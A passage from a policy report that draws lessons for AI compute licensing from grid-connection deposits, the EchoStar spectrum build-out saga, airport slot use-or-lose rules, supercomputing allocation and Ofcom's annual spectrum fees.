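Ofgem planned to decide on the deposit later in 2026, and it was still a proposal on 20 November, so there are no results to judge. Ofgem understands that Spain's deposit has had only a limited effect on the data-centre queue there, though at €40,000 per megawatt it is less than a fifth of Ofgem's lowest proposed rate.

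Under a policy announced on 28 October, British ministers would also choose "strategic" data centres and help them to the front of the queue. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains that such a project must pass five tests, one of which is to make credible commitments for the grid capacity it requests.

### No single federal rule in the United States

In October 2025 the US Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national reforms for connecting large electricity users. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that dealing with operators individually has limited litigation in the past.

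All six had filed proposals by 1 December. The proposals share some tools, including upfront deposits and readiness requirements, but differ on who pays for upgrades and whether a project must bring its own power supply, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). ERCOT is not among the six.

### Whom the tests keep out

A large technology company can easily put up £23.75 million, while a new company with a good site may not be able to. Ofgem has tried to reduce this disadvantage by making the deposit refundable and proportional to the project's size, and by letting developers use a bank guarantee instead of cash. A company without a credit rating can show committed financial support. Ofgem also decided against judging developers by their past projects, since newcomers have none. Under NRG's proposal for Texas, the deposit would have been much smaller,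 at $10,000 per megawatt, and refundable after three years of operation.

A refund does not compensate developers for having their money tied up for years. Ofgem's model values a 100 MW data centre connecting in 2035 at £127 million without a deposit and £84 million, a third less, with a cash deposit at the highest rate. Ofgem looked mainly at the annual rate of return, which falls only from 14.7% to 13.0%, and concluded that its range of deposit rates would not materially affect viable projects. For a 2029 connection at the lowest rate, the loss is only £5 million out of £210 million. The deposit therefore costs most for developers who wait longest for the network to connect them. Paying interest on the deposit would help, as would starting with a small deposit and raising it as the connection date approaches.

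Ofgem also argues that if an established data-centre operator can't raise the deposit, investors probably doubt the project. This argument is reasonable for a company that lenders know well, but weaker for a start-up, because lenders find its plans hard to judge.

Deposits also do little to restrain the richest companies. At Ofgem's lowest rate, the deposit for one gigawatt would be £237.5 million, well under 1% of Microsoft's planned spending for the year. Such a company could hold places in the queue to keep out rivals and would easily pass the financial tests.

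### Proof of readiness for a compute licence

A body that issued compute licences could ask for four similar kinds of proof.

| Proof | What an applicant could show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power contract | A connection agreement with a capacity and a start date | The network company may deliver late |
| Site | Ownership or a lease, planning permission and a cooling design | The applicant may be using the same site to support another application |
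| Chip delivery slot | An order naming the supplier, quantity and delivery date | An order that is free to cancel proves little |
| Technical team | Named engineers, or a contract with an experienced operator | Staff can leave, and new companies have little record to show |

The issuing body should check that the documents are consistent. If each chip needs about 1.5 kW including cooling, 20,000 licensed chips need 30 MW, and a 10 MW contract would leave two-thirds of them switched off. The dates should match too, so that the chips do not arrive long before the power.

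Some applicants could be unable to prove they are ready because a supplier will not promise chips to a company without a licence. British developers told Ofgem they had the same problem with customers who won't sign until a connection is certain. Ofgem's answer, a preliminary agreement first and a binding one later, would also work for chips.

A company that rents its computing doesn't need a site or a power contract, so it could show its cloud provider's documents instead. An applicant for subsidised chip-hours would need only a team and work that is ready to run. Most of the list is irrelevant to a model-access licence.

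A year spent checking applicants is a small part of the life of a grid connection, which lasts for decades, but it would use up much of the time when a chip is most useful. The body that issues compute licences could therefore prepare a list of qualified applicants before it has licences to award. A failed grid project may leave the network company with equipment that nobody needs, whereas the licensing body builds nothing for the applicant. If it has capped the number of licences, the main harm from a bad award is that another company goes without one.

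The four proofs would not have prevented the H200 sales from stalling, because the sales lacked only Beijing's permission. Applicants would also have to state which other authorities can stop them from deploying, and whether those authorities have agreed.

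## Deadlines to build: the case of EchoStar's spectrum

A company that proves it is ready to deploy can still decide not to once it has the licence. Issuing bodies therefore often add a build-out requirement, a use requirement to build a stated amount by a stated date. Radio regulators have long used these, and the biggest recent test was in the United States, where the satellite-television company Dish Network and its parent, EchoStar, spent years collecting mobile spectrum, left much of it underused, and then agreed to sell a large part of it for about $40 billion.

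### What the holder must build

Dish bought some of its licences in the 600 MHz band, and the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on their sale to AT&T sets out the usual rules for that band. The holder must offer a reliable signal to at least 40% of the people in the licence area within six years of the licence's first issue, and to at least 75% within 12 years. Because the requirement is based on population, not area, a holder can meet much of it by covering towns. Rural carriers would prefer a test based on area, but the FCC considers population the clearer measure.

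After each deadline, the holder files a notice with maps of its coverage. A regulator can also demand drive tests, in which engineers measure the signal from a moving car. The FCC got T-Mobile and Dish to commit to drive tests when T-Mobile merged with Sprint in 2020, but refused T-Mobile's request to require AT&T to do them.

A holder that misses the interim date gets less time to reach the final one. If it misses the final date, its licence for that area ends automatically and the holder can never regain it. The FCC set a milder penalty for some older licences in the 700 MHz band. There, a holder that misses the interim date gets a shorter licence term, and one that misses the final date loses only the parts of the area it does not serve.

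### Why regulators extend deadlines

Suppose a holder reaches its deadline with half its network built and needs two more years to finish. If the regulator takes the licence back, a new auction may take a year, and the winner may need four years to build. An extension would bring full service three years sooner, and existing customers' phones would keep working in the meantime. Taking the licence back could add years more if the old holder sues or files for bankruptcy, as NextWave did.

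A regulator that judges each case on its merits will therefore often extend the deadline. The FCC may waive a deadline if enforcing it would defeat the purpose of the rule, or if the circumstances are unusual. A holder in trouble can usually argue one or the other. But holders can foresee this before they start, and if they expect an extension, the deadline gives them little reason to hurry.

Regulators also want other things from the companies they license, and they can trade a deadline for them. The US government did this with Dish.

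### From satellite company to fourth carrier

In 2012 Dish acquired two bankrupt satellite operators, DBSD and TerreStar. The FCC then opened their frequencies, now called the AWS-4 band, to mobile networks on the ground. Dish later added licences in the neighbouring H block and the 600 MHz band. Companies it backed won AWS-3 licences in an auction that ended in 2015. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) dates Dish's missed deadlines back to 2017.

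In 2019 T-Mobile and Sprint wanted to merge, which would leave the United States with three national mobile networks. The Justice Department insisted on a fourth, although the FCC's leadership would have accepted three, according to Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar's 5G build, spectrum use*. Dish agreed to buy Sprint's Boost Mobile brand for about $1.4 billion and to build a new national 5G network. In return it asked for more time to meet the build deadlines on its licences.

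The FCC granted the extensions in September 2020 and wrote Dish's promises into the licences. Dish agreed to meet its deadlines on the AWS-4 and H-block licences only with 5G broadband. It also promised not to sell its 600 MHz licences for six years without the FCC's approval, which discouraged it from taking the extra time and then selling them.

Dish did build a network. Its wireless subsidiary, Dish Wireless, and related companies said in a bankruptcy filing that they had spent more than $13 billion on it from 2020 to 2025, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), issued in July. Octus reports that the FCC confirmed in October 2023 that Dish had met all its commitments for that June, including those on population coverage. SpaceX later disputed this, using satellite measurements of signal strength to argue that Dish had never covered the required 70% of the population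 with its AWS-4 licences.

By then Dish had also bought licences in the 3.45 GHz band, in an auction that closed in January 2022. It became a subsidiary of EchoStar at the end of 2023. In September 2024 EchoStar asked for more time on some of its 2025 deadlines and offered to build faster elsewhere by the end of 2024. The FCC agreed and moved the deadline for certain 600 MHz licences from June 2025 to June 2028. VTel Wireless, a small Vermont carrier that had bid unsuccessfully against Dish in earlier auctions, asked the FCC to reconsider.

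### The threat and the sales

The FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, opened an inquiry in May 2025. He complained that EchoStar had "negotiated behind closed doors" to get the 2024 extension, and that Boost had fewer customers than when Dish bought it. Boost's subscribers fell from about 9.4 million in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024. EchoStar told the FCC in May 2025 that 1.3 million of them were on its own network, while the rest used capacity it rented from AT&T and T-Mobile. According to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026), Carr threatened to revoke the licences after SpaceX alleged that Dish "barely uses" the spectrum. SpaceX had an obvious interest in making that claim because it wanted frequencies for a satellite phone service.

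EchoStar said the inquiry had put its whole business in doubt. It withheld about $326 million in interest due on 30 May, and a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering bankruptcy. In June President Trump reportedly met Carr and EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, and encouraged them to reach a deal. EchoStar made the overdue payment within the grace period but then announced that it would skip another.

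On 26 August EchoStar announced that it would sell its 3.45 GHz and 600 MHz licences to AT&T for about $23 billion. On 8 September it said it would sell its AWS-4 and H-block licences to SpaceX for about $17 billion. Carr wrote to Ergen the same day to end the inquiry. He said he had told staff to dismiss VTel's petition and to find that EchoStar had met its build-out obligations.

Both EchoStar's critics and its defenders can cite that letter. EchoStar had maintained that it was meeting its obligations, and the FCC had agreed that it met the 2023 deadlines. But the 2025 deadlines for most of the licences had since passed. EchoStar had filed notices that it had built on some of them and asked for more time on the others, and the licences stayed active while these filings were pending. When the FCC approved the sales in May 2026, it treated the filings as moot because the buyers would get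 new deadlines. The approvals therefore never settled whether EchoStar had met the old deadlines, and automatic cancellation was never triggered.

### What EchoStar paid

The figures below for the AT&T licences come from Capacity. Those for the SpaceX licences come from Frank Rayal of the consultancy Xona Partners, quoted in Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals*.

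| Buyer | Licences | EchoStar paid | Agreed sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 3.45 GHz and 600 MHz | over $13.5 billion | about $23 billion |
| SpaceX | AWS-4 and H block | just over $4.4 billion | about $17 billion |

EchoStar therefore agreed to sell the spectrum for about $40 billion, after paying about $18 billion for it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026) gives a final total of $42.6 billion. The extra $2.6 billion is probably for AWS-3 licences that SpaceX added to its purchase in November 2025. Rayal's estimate does not cover those licences.

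The $22 billion gain is less impressive as a yearly return. Dish bought the AT&T licences in 2017 and 2022. If it paid about half the total each time, they rose in value by roughly 8% or 9% a year. The SpaceX licences nearly quadrupled in value over some 13 years, or about 11% a year. The $13 billion spent on the network, much of which is now useless to EchoStar, would offset more than half the gain, and interest on the company's debts would reduce it further. EchoStar would probably have made more money by buying the spectrum and building almost nothing, even though the deadlines were meant to encourage building.

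### Twenty-three thousand sites in under three months

Before the FCC had approved the purchase, AT&T leased the 3.45 GHz spectrum from EchoStar for a short term. By 17 November 2025, less than three months after the deal, AT&T was using the spectrum at nearly 23,000 cell sites in more than 5,300 cities. It reported that download speeds rose by up to 80% for its mobile customers and up to 55% for its home wireless customers.

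The two companies told the FCC that this spectrum had been entirely unused. AT&T already owned the frequencies next to it and had radios that engineers could retune remotely, while EchoStar would have had to install equipment at every site. The 23,000 sites are therefore a poor measure of what EchoStar could have done alone, but they give a fair idea of what customers had gone without, because EchoStar could have leased the spectrum to AT&T earlier. The speed gains are maximums, so the average gain was presumably smaller.

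This idle band was the clearest case of waste, but EchoStar had broken no deadline. The build-out rule gives holders of 3.45 GHz licences four years before their first coverage test, and EchoStar's had not run out.

### New deadlines for the buyers

The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. The AT&T sale closed in July, and SpaceX expects to take over its licences around 30 November 2027. Both buyers got new build-out requirements. AT&T's apply to the 600 MHz band, which it has never used and which requires new radios and antennas. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the SpaceX sale replaced rules written for towers with rules that suit a satellite network.

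| Deadline | AT&T must cover | SpaceX must provide a usable outdoor signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 40% of the people in all its 600 MHz areas combined | 70% of the time in 90% of each licence area |
| 2031 | 75% of those people, and 40% in each licence area | 80% of the time in 90% of each area |
| 2036 | 75% of the people in each licence area | 90% of the time in 90% of each area, with a stronger signal |

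SpaceX must also reach minimum upload speeds and data capacity. It must support its claims with measurements or customer data, collected under a plan that the FCC approves in advance. If either company misses an interim target, its later deadlines move forward, and SpaceX could lose up to three of its nine years. If a company misses the final target in an area, it loses the licence for that area.

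The FCC (2026) said in a press release that AT&T must build its 600 MHz network years faster than the ordinary rules require. This is true counting from 2026, because AT&T has ten years and the ordinary rules allow 12. But EchoStar's deadline for most of these licences had been June 2025, and the latest extension ran to June 2028. Some areas may now wait until 2036 for the network, 19 years after Dish bought the licences.

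The FCC has a rule against extending a deadline just so that a buyer can finish what the seller failed to build. It decided the rule did not apply because it was setting new deadlines instead of extending old ones. A future licence holder that is running late could reasonably conclude that selling its licence will bring new deadlines.

### The companies that built the network

In September 2025 Dish Wireless began telling thousands of suppliers that it no longer had to honour its contracts, arguing that the FCC's inquiry was an extraordinary event. Capacity put the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion. One tower company, Crown Castle, wanted over $3.5 billion.

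As a condition of both sales, the FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for suppliers who settle their claims or win in court. EchoStar called the condition illegal and said it had already settled with hundreds of suppliers. The contractors' association NATE praised the condition, according to Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*.

Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026. This meant the fund might have to pay the $8.8 billion that Dish Wireless owed to another EchoStar company, which would have used up all the money. The FCC ruled this out on 30 July, two days after EchoStar paid in the $2.4 billion. The threat of revocation was aimed at EchoStar, but much of the cost could still fall on companies that did the building the licences required.

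### Success or windfall?

Supporters of the outcome stress that the spectrum went to companies able to use it. Jeffrey Westling of the American Action Forum, a think tank, wrote that a forced sale "isn't the worst outcome", because taking the licences back for a new auction would have been slow. Recon Analytics' *115 MHz Off the Shelf* praises the new deadlines and says EchoStar could not have built its network at scale anyway. EchoStar agreed to the first sale within four months of the inquiry's start, after years in which ordinary deadlines had achieved much less.

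Debt may have mattered as much as the threat of revocation. Roger Entner of Recon Analytics said debts and losses had left EchoStar no choice but to sell. The inquiry probably made its money problems worse, so the two causes are hard to separate. A richer company could have fought revocation in court and kept the spectrum idle meanwhile.

It is also too early to say that the sales have put most of the spectrum to use. The 3.45 GHz licences account for about 30 of the 115 megahertz sold. Use of the rest may fall before it rises, because EchoStar planned to switch off its own network before the sales closed, and the FCC had to suspend a rule that cancels licences after 180 days without service.

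The main complaint is that EchoStar kept the profit. T-Mobile asked the FCC to cancel the unbuilt 600 MHz licences to "prevent unjust enrichment". The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, wanted the FCC to take spectrum back and auction it again. Both had something to gain, since they compete with AT&T or might have bought the licences. The FCC answered that its rules do not forbid the sale of unbuilt licences and that EchoStar's were still active. At the same prices, a new auction would have raised about $40 billion for the public, but perhaps only after a court battle as long as NextWave's.

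Small carriers also objected that the spectrum was going to a company that already had plenty. AT&T now holds a third or more of the frequencies below 1 GHz, which travel farthest, in market areas home to about 65% of Americans. The FCC thought harm to competition unlikely because T-Mobile and Verizon also have substantial holdings and Boost had only about 1.2% of the market. It refused to make AT&T pass some licences on to rural carriers, saying such a remedy belonged in a general rule. Still, the government had given Dish extra time to create a fourth national network, but did not get that network or timely use of the spectrum.

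The FCC could have claimed part of the profit without cancelling any licences. It had already attached a payment for suppliers to the sales. If holders knew they would lose, say, half of any gain on licences they had not built out by the deadline, they would have less reason to wait for a better price, and they could still sell to somebody able to build.

### A deadline for a compute licence

Unlike EchoStar's spectrum, which rose in value during the delay, chips would lose value while they sat idle. If a chip is useful for five years, a one-year delay wastes at least a fifth of its working life, and the first year is usually the most valuable. A three-year extension, like the one EchoStar got on some licences in 2024, would use up 60% of that life. Deadlines for delivered chips should therefore be set in months. A holder might have to install and power 40% of them within three months of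 delivery and 75% within six, though the right figures would depend on the size of the project.

A holder could avoid such a deadline by delaying delivery, so the licence would also need deadlines for ordering and receiving the chips. These could be longer, because building a data centre takes longer than installing a rack, and chips do not lose value before they are made.

The penalty could follow the milder 700 MHz rule. If a company has a licence for 20,000 chips and has 14,000 running on the final date, it keeps the right to those 14,000 and loses the right to the other 6,000. If it has not bought the remaining chips, the issuing body can offer the right to the next qualified applicant straight away. If the chips are already in its warehouse, the issuing body would have to allow or order the company to sell them. Cancelling a spectrum licence is easier because it leaves no hardware that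 the next holder needs.

Replacing a holder might be quicker for compute, however. A regulator hesitates to revoke a spectrum licence partly because a new network takes years to build. A company that already has a powered hall with empty racks could have the chips running within weeks, so the threat to take them away would be easier to believe. The issuing body could still extend the deadline when a grid connection is late through no fault of the holder, but only if the holder lends its chips in the meantime to somebody who can power them.

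All these deadlines test whether the holder has built something, so a holder can meet them with a network that few people use. The FCC accepted that Dish had met its coverage targets, which for the AWS-4 band meant covering 70% of the population, or more than 200 million people, but Dish's network had only 1.3 million customers. A compute licensee could likewise install and power all its chips by the deadline but have little work to run on them.

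## Minimum-use rules, and how use of compute can be measured

A minimum-use rule requires a licence holder to use a stated share of its rights in every period for as long as it keeps the licence, whereas a deadline to build tests the holder only once or twice. The best-known minimum-use rule is "use it or lose it" at busy airports, where an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a given time on a given date.

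### How airports count use

In Europe the rule comes from the European Union's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993), and Britain has kept its own version. Independent coordinators hand out airport slots in series of at least five, all at the same time on the same day of the week during one summer or winter season. An airline that operates at least 80% of a series can have it again a year later, but otherwise loses the whole series.

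ACL's *Guidance to Historic Determination at Level 3 Airports* (2026) explains how Britain's coordinator counts slot use. A daily 13:30 departure counts as seven series, one for each day of the week. In a 31-week summer, the airline must fly on at least 25 Mondays, 25 Tuesdays and so on. With only 24 Mondays, it would lose its Monday slots, even if it never missed a flight on any other day. A flight still counts if the airline moves it to a slightly different time, though at Heathrow it must stay within the same clock hour.

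An airline can miss the target without penalty for certain reasons outside its control, such as a closed airport or the grounding of the aircraft it normally uses. During the 2026 fuel crisis, the European Commission accepted documented shortages of jet fuel as an excuse but not high fuel prices, according to Travel Extra's *Europe's airports welcome Commission guidance on airport slot rules*. The same distinction would work for compute, because a licensee can still run its chips when electricity is expensive but not when its power supply fails.

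Lost series go into a pool, along with any new capacity. The coordinator offers half of the pool to new entrants first, which broadly means airlines that would still hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day. The pool is small where incumbents meet the target. At Sydney, airlines flew 90% of their slots in the winter 2025 season and had valid reasons for not flying another 5%, according to the Australian trade site Travel Weekly.

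The rule measures use by the number of flights, not passengers. Under the Dutch coordinator ACNL's policy, *Definition of series and determination of historic entitlements* (2026), an airline can change the aircraft, the number of seats or the destination without putting its series of slots at risk.

The 20% margin could also let an airline keep slots it doesn't need. Suppose an airline holds six series at similar times but wants to fly only five of them, or 155 flights over 31 weeks. It can skip six flights in each of the five series and still meet the target. If it moves those 30 flights to the times of the sixth series, which needs only 25, it keeps all six. ACNL and ACL both forbid this.

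### Flights to keep a slot

In the winter of 2021–22 the EU had lowered the target to 50% because of the pandemic. Lufthansa said it would still have to operate 18,000 flights solely to keep its slots (Hetzner 2022, *Airlines square off with the EU and one another*). About 3,000 of these were at its subsidiary Brussels Airlines, according to DW.

The Commission replied that demand was not the problem, since European air traffic in the first days of January was at 77% of its 2019 level. It also pointed out that airlines could ask to be excused where governments had imposed flight bans. Lufthansa answered that asking took a lot of time and required approval from both airports. Ryanair, which wanted some of the slots, told Lufthansa to sell the seats cheaply. Lufthansa then told Business Traveller that it had never spoken of "ghost flights", only of unnecessary flights with few passengers (*Ryanair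 tells Lufthansa to sell seats at low fares*, 2022).

Lufthansa had a clear interest in a high number because it was lobbying for looser rules. But the Commission's figure doesn't refute Lufthansa's, because traffic across a whole continent can recover while particular routes stay nearly empty. Greenpeace's widely repeated estimate of 100,000 such flights across Europe is weaker than both. Which?'s *What are ghost flights and why are they so controversial* explains that Greenpeace scaled up Lufthansa's number using the company's 17% market share, which assumes that every other airline behaved as Lufthansa said it did.

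Planes also fly nearly empty for reasons other than the slot rule. Between March 2020 and September 2021, 14,472 flights left the UK with less than 10% of their passenger capacity filled, according to Travel Weekly's *CAA figures show more than 14,000 'ghost flights' amid pandemic*. The rule was suspended at the time, so it can't have caused these flights. Many were probably carrying cargo (Noakes, 2022, *Data reveals thousands of pandemic 'ghost flights'*).

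Better evidence comes from Newark, near New York, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) abolished slot control in late 2016. United and its regional partners had held almost 80% of the slots. The FAA had been turning down new flights because it had no slots left, yet on summer weekday afternoons and evenings in 2015 airlines scheduled an average of 72 flights an hour against a limit of 81. By early 2017, flights by small aircraft between Newark and Philadelphia, only 80 miles away, had fallen by nearly 77% in two years. Airlines had apparently been using small planes to occupy slots. United and its partners accounted for only 35% of this fall, although they had held the most slots. Low-cost airlines entered some routes after the change, but delays grew longer.

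### What happened when regulators relaxed the rule

The EU suspended its rule completely until March 2021, then set the target at 50% and raised it to 64% and then 75%. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2038* (2022) restored the 80% target from summer 2023.

Suspending the rule avoids wasted flights, but it lets incumbents keep slots that others would use. Wizz Air, a low-cost airline, opposed an extension in 2020 because it hoped to pick up slots at congested airports such as London Gatwick. The EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, extended the waiver anyway but conceded that airlines did not always release slots in time for others to use them, according to ch-aviation's *European Commission to extend slot waiver for winter 2020/21*. Later waivers required airlines to hand back unwanted slots at least three weeks ahead. If an airline lost a series of slots, another airline that had flown at least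 five of them got priority for that series the next year.

In summer 2026 the British government let airlines return up to 10% of their slots in two stages because of the fuel situation. Returned slots counted as operated, under ACL's *Guidance UK Government Alleviation Middle East Conflict* (2026). Airlines at nine airports returned 7,564 of their 970,278 slots, or 0.8%, according to ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026). A few used the relief heavily, including Etihad, which returned every slot it was allowed to at Manchester in the first stage. But most airlines evidently wanted to fly, or could keep their cancellations within the 20% of slots they were already allowed to leave unused.

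A minimum-use rule can even reduce total use. In *The Welfare Effects of Use-or-Lose Provisions in Markets with Dominant Firms*, Gale and O'Brien (2013) found that when a dominant firm is more efficient than its small rivals, such a rule leads it to buy capacity from them, and total output falls. An example much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose airlines must use 80% of their slots. A large airline holds 100 slots and uses 80, while small airlines hold 50 and use them all, for a total of 130 flights. If the large airline buys 20 of the small airlines' slots, it needs to use only 96 of its 120, and the total can fall to 126. Gale and O'Brien found the overall effect on welfare ambiguous because it depends on the market, as GCER's *Gale and O’Brien sing the blues over Use-or-Lose!* (2012) explains. For compute, the danger would be greatest where one developer could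 buy licences from many small ones, and an ownership cap would limit that danger.

### Three measures of compute use

An airline has used a slot once its plane lands or takes off, but no equivalent event shows that a chip has been used. A user can reserve a chip without running anything on it, a job can occupy the chip while doing almost no calculation, and a chip can calculate at full speed without producing anything anybody wants.

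If a licence covers N chips for T hours, the holder has N × T chip-hours. Each kind of use then has its own measure:

- The reservation rate is the number of chip-hours that users have booked, divided by N × T.
- Occupancy is the number of chip-hours during which a job has chips assigned to it, divided by N × T.
- The useful-work rate is W / (N × T × P), where W is the number of operations that worthwhile jobs needed and P is the most operations one chip can do in an hour.

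Engineers use a version of the last measure, called model FLOPs utilisation, to judge how efficiently a training run uses its chips. Even well-run training often scores below 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The airports' 80% threshold would therefore be too high for useful work. A regulator would be more likely to apply it to occupancy, which schedulers already record.

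Suppose a company has a licence for 1,000 chips and must keep occupancy at 80% or above. In a 30-day month it has 720,000 chip-hours. Its staff reserve all of them but have real work for only 144,000. For another 216,000 chip-hours, researchers leave sessions open with nothing running. The company fills 230,400 more by repeating old test jobs to stay above the target. The real jobs run at 40% of the chips' peak speed.

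| Measure | Chip-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation rate | 720,000 | 100% |
| Occupancy | 590,400 | 82% |
| Occupancy by real work | 144,000 | 20% |
| Useful-work rate | 144,000 at 40% of peak speed | 8% |

The company passes. Another company that used 80% of its capacity, all for real work at the same speed, would have a useful-work rate of 32% and do four times as much useful work.

Cheating is also much cheaper for a company with idle chips than for an airline. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the repeated test jobs cost about $28,000 a month, on chips that might have cost $35 million. An empty flight needs fuel and a crew, and people at the airport can see it, whereas nobody outside the company would notice the test jobs. Airports have struggled with wasteful flights despite the cost and visibility, so a simple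 occupancy rule for chips would probably produce more waste.

### What a regulator could check

Billing records are the easiest evidence to get when the licensee rents its chips. The cloud provider produces them, so the licensee can't easily alter them, and they reveal little about the licensee's work. But they usually show how much compute a customer paid to reserve, which may differ from how much it used. A company that owns its chips has no such bills, and two affiliated companies could invoice each other for work that never happened.

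Power draw is harder to fake cheaply. A busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one, so a meter would reveal the open sessions in the example, but not the repeated test jobs, which could draw as much power as real training. Metering could also make honest work look idle, since some jobs that serve customers spend much of their time moving data and use less power than training. A meter for the whole building would combine the licensed chips' power use with that of everything else there.

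Workload reports could list each job's purpose, length and number of chips. Of these sources, only they could separate real work from padding, but the licensee writes them itself, and they reveal the most confidential information. If a report lists one training job on 8,000 chips for 60 days, a rival that knows the type of chip can estimate the size of the run. For chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The timing might also reveal when a new model is due. A cloud provider's reports would expose its customers' secrets as well as its own.

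An independent auditor could read the job logs on the company's premises and tell the regulator only whether the company had met the target. This would protect secrets better than sending the logs to a government office. To catch jobs run only to meet the target, the auditor could pick jobs at random and ask who used the results. The audit would take skilled people and still rely on judgement, because a failed experiment can look much like a pointless one. For a small licence, it could easily cost more than the idle chips are worth.

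### How supercomputing centres take hours back

Public supercomputing centres have an easier task, because they run the machines themselves and review each project before granting it time. They give researchers a budget of computing hours and deduct from it as jobs run.

NERSC, the US Energy Department's centre in Berkeley, California, has granted computing hours for a year at a time, and unused hours did not carry over. It has also taken hours back partway through the year from projects that were well behind in using them, so that others could use them. The Jülich centre in Germany, which hosts the European supercomputer JUPITER, has divided grants into monthly quotas. A project could use what was left of the previous month's quota or draw early on the next month's, but older hours lapsed.

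Yearly budgets can cause the same last-minute rush as permits that lapse. A machine might supply 3 million hours a quarter, with budgets that add up to the full 12 million for the year. If projects have used only 7.2 million hours by the end of September, they have 4.8 million left, but the machine can supply only 3 million more. The other 1.8 million went unused earlier in the year, and queues grow as projects compete for what remains. Taking hours back in spring or setting monthly quotas deals with the problem while there is still machine time to reassign. Both measures are harder on projects whose work comes in bursts, such as a team that spends six months preparing data for one large run, and Jülich's three-month window would help that team only a little.

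Unused hours waste less capacity on a shared machine than on chips reserved for one licensee. When a project has nothing to run, the scheduler can give its chips to the next job in the queue. The project loses part of its allotted hours, but the chips stay in use. A government that subsidises chip-hours could get much of the benefit of a minimum-use rule by pooling chips this way, with less need to police each user.

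But both centres charge a project for the time its jobs occupy the machine, whether or not they use it efficiently. Reviewing each project beforehand does more to ensure that the work is useful.

### Why the rule conflicts with a cap

Minimum-use rules suit an issuing body that wants its capacity used, but a government that caps compute to slow AI development wants less used. Suppose it issues permits for 100 units a year, and developers would choose to use 70. A rule that takes permits away from anyone using less than 80% of theirs would push developers to use at least 80. They might meet the rule partly with useless computing, which would waste electricity. But a developer that has to run its chips anyway would rather run experiments, which could speed up the progress the government is trying to slow.

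A developer gains by under-reporting its computing under a cap and by over-reporting it under a minimum-use rule. An auditor would have to check for both, perhaps in the same company in the same year.

Minimum-use rules raise a similar problem for restricted models. A developer that limits access to a model because it could help with cyberattacks has no reason to make approved customers use it more than they need to.

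Idle permits can still harm competition under a cap if a large company holds them to keep rivals out. The government could let developers hand back permits they don't need, and then cancel them rather than reissue them. The FAA does something close to this at New York's JFK and LaGuardia airports, where it has too few air traffic controllers. Until October 2027, airlines there can return up to 10% of their slots, and the FAA treats the returned slots as used. *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a post on the blog View from the Wing, says that no other airline may use the returned slots even temporarily, and complains that incumbents keep their rights without having to offer the flights. A compute regulator could avoid that complaint by awarding permits afresh each year, so that a company that handed one back would have no claim to a permit the following year.

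## Charging for time held: annual fees, self-assessed prices and Google's internal chip market

A minimum-use rule works only if someone can tell real work from work run only to meet the minimum. A holding charge avoids that problem because the holder owes the same amount whether its chips are busy or idle. The charge is meant to make a company sell or hand back a licence it gets little from.

Suppose a licence is worth 10 a year to a company that leaves it idle in case it needs it later, and 25 a year to a second company with spare power. If the licence is free to keep, the first company can hold it indefinitely. With an annual charge of 20, the first company would lose 10 a year by keeping the licence, so it would give it up. The second company could then take it over and still gain 5 a year. A charge of 5 would be too low to make the first company give up the licence, and at 30 neither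 company would want it, so it would sit unused with the regulator.

The charge won't make a company deploy sooner if it plans to keep the licence anyway, as a developer waiting for news about demand might. It also won't make an incumbent give up its licence if the incumbent gains more than 25 a year from keeping a rival out.

### Britain's annual spectrum fees

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has usually auctioned mobile spectrum for an initial term of 15 to 20 years. After that, the holder can normally keep its licence but pays an annual fee. Ofcom sets the fee at its estimate of the spectrum's market value, which gives an operator that values the spectrum less a reason to return or sell it (Ofcom, 2024). It has charged market-value fees in two bands since 2018 and in a third since the end of 2021. By late 2023, these fees came to about £318 million a year, or 2.5% of the mobile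 industry's retail revenue.

Ofcom's main example of the policy working is Arqiva, a British company that runs broadcasting masts and held a national licence in the 28 GHz band. In 2023 Arqiva returned most of that licence, before the new fee had begun. Ofcom said the spectrum had been underused and started considering it for other purposes, including satellite ground stations. This is good evidence that a charge can lead a holder to return an idle licence, but it is only one case, and Arqiva did not have to worry about helping a rival mobile network.

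Any effect on the mobile operators is harder to see. Apart from like-for-like swaps, they have made only one spectrum trade in Britain, when BT sold 25 megahertz to Virgin Media O2 in 2020. That spectrum was in a band with no market-value fee, so the fees can't explain the sale. Ofcom thinks operators are reluctant to sell partly because the buyer would usually be a direct competitor, and partly because a licence with no end date might become more valuable later. An annual fee makes waiting more expensive, but doesn't reduce the fear of helping a competitor. The lack of trades could also mean that the companies that value the spectrum most already hold it.

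Setting the fee is difficult because Ofcom has to infer a market value from auctions in Britain and abroad, which are becoming rarer. The best user may give up its spectrum if the fee is too high, while someone making poor use of it can afford to keep it if the fee is too low. Ofcom considers the first mistake worse and has tried to err on the low side. Even so, Ofcom (2025) cut the fees in the 900 and 1800 MHz bands by 26% and raised those in the 2100 MHz band by 6%, reducing the total from about £325 million to £265 million a year. If the new figures are right, operators had come to pay about 35% too much in the 900 and 1800 MHz bands. An operator that leaves 10 MHz idle in the 900 MHz band still owes £10.3 million a year for it.

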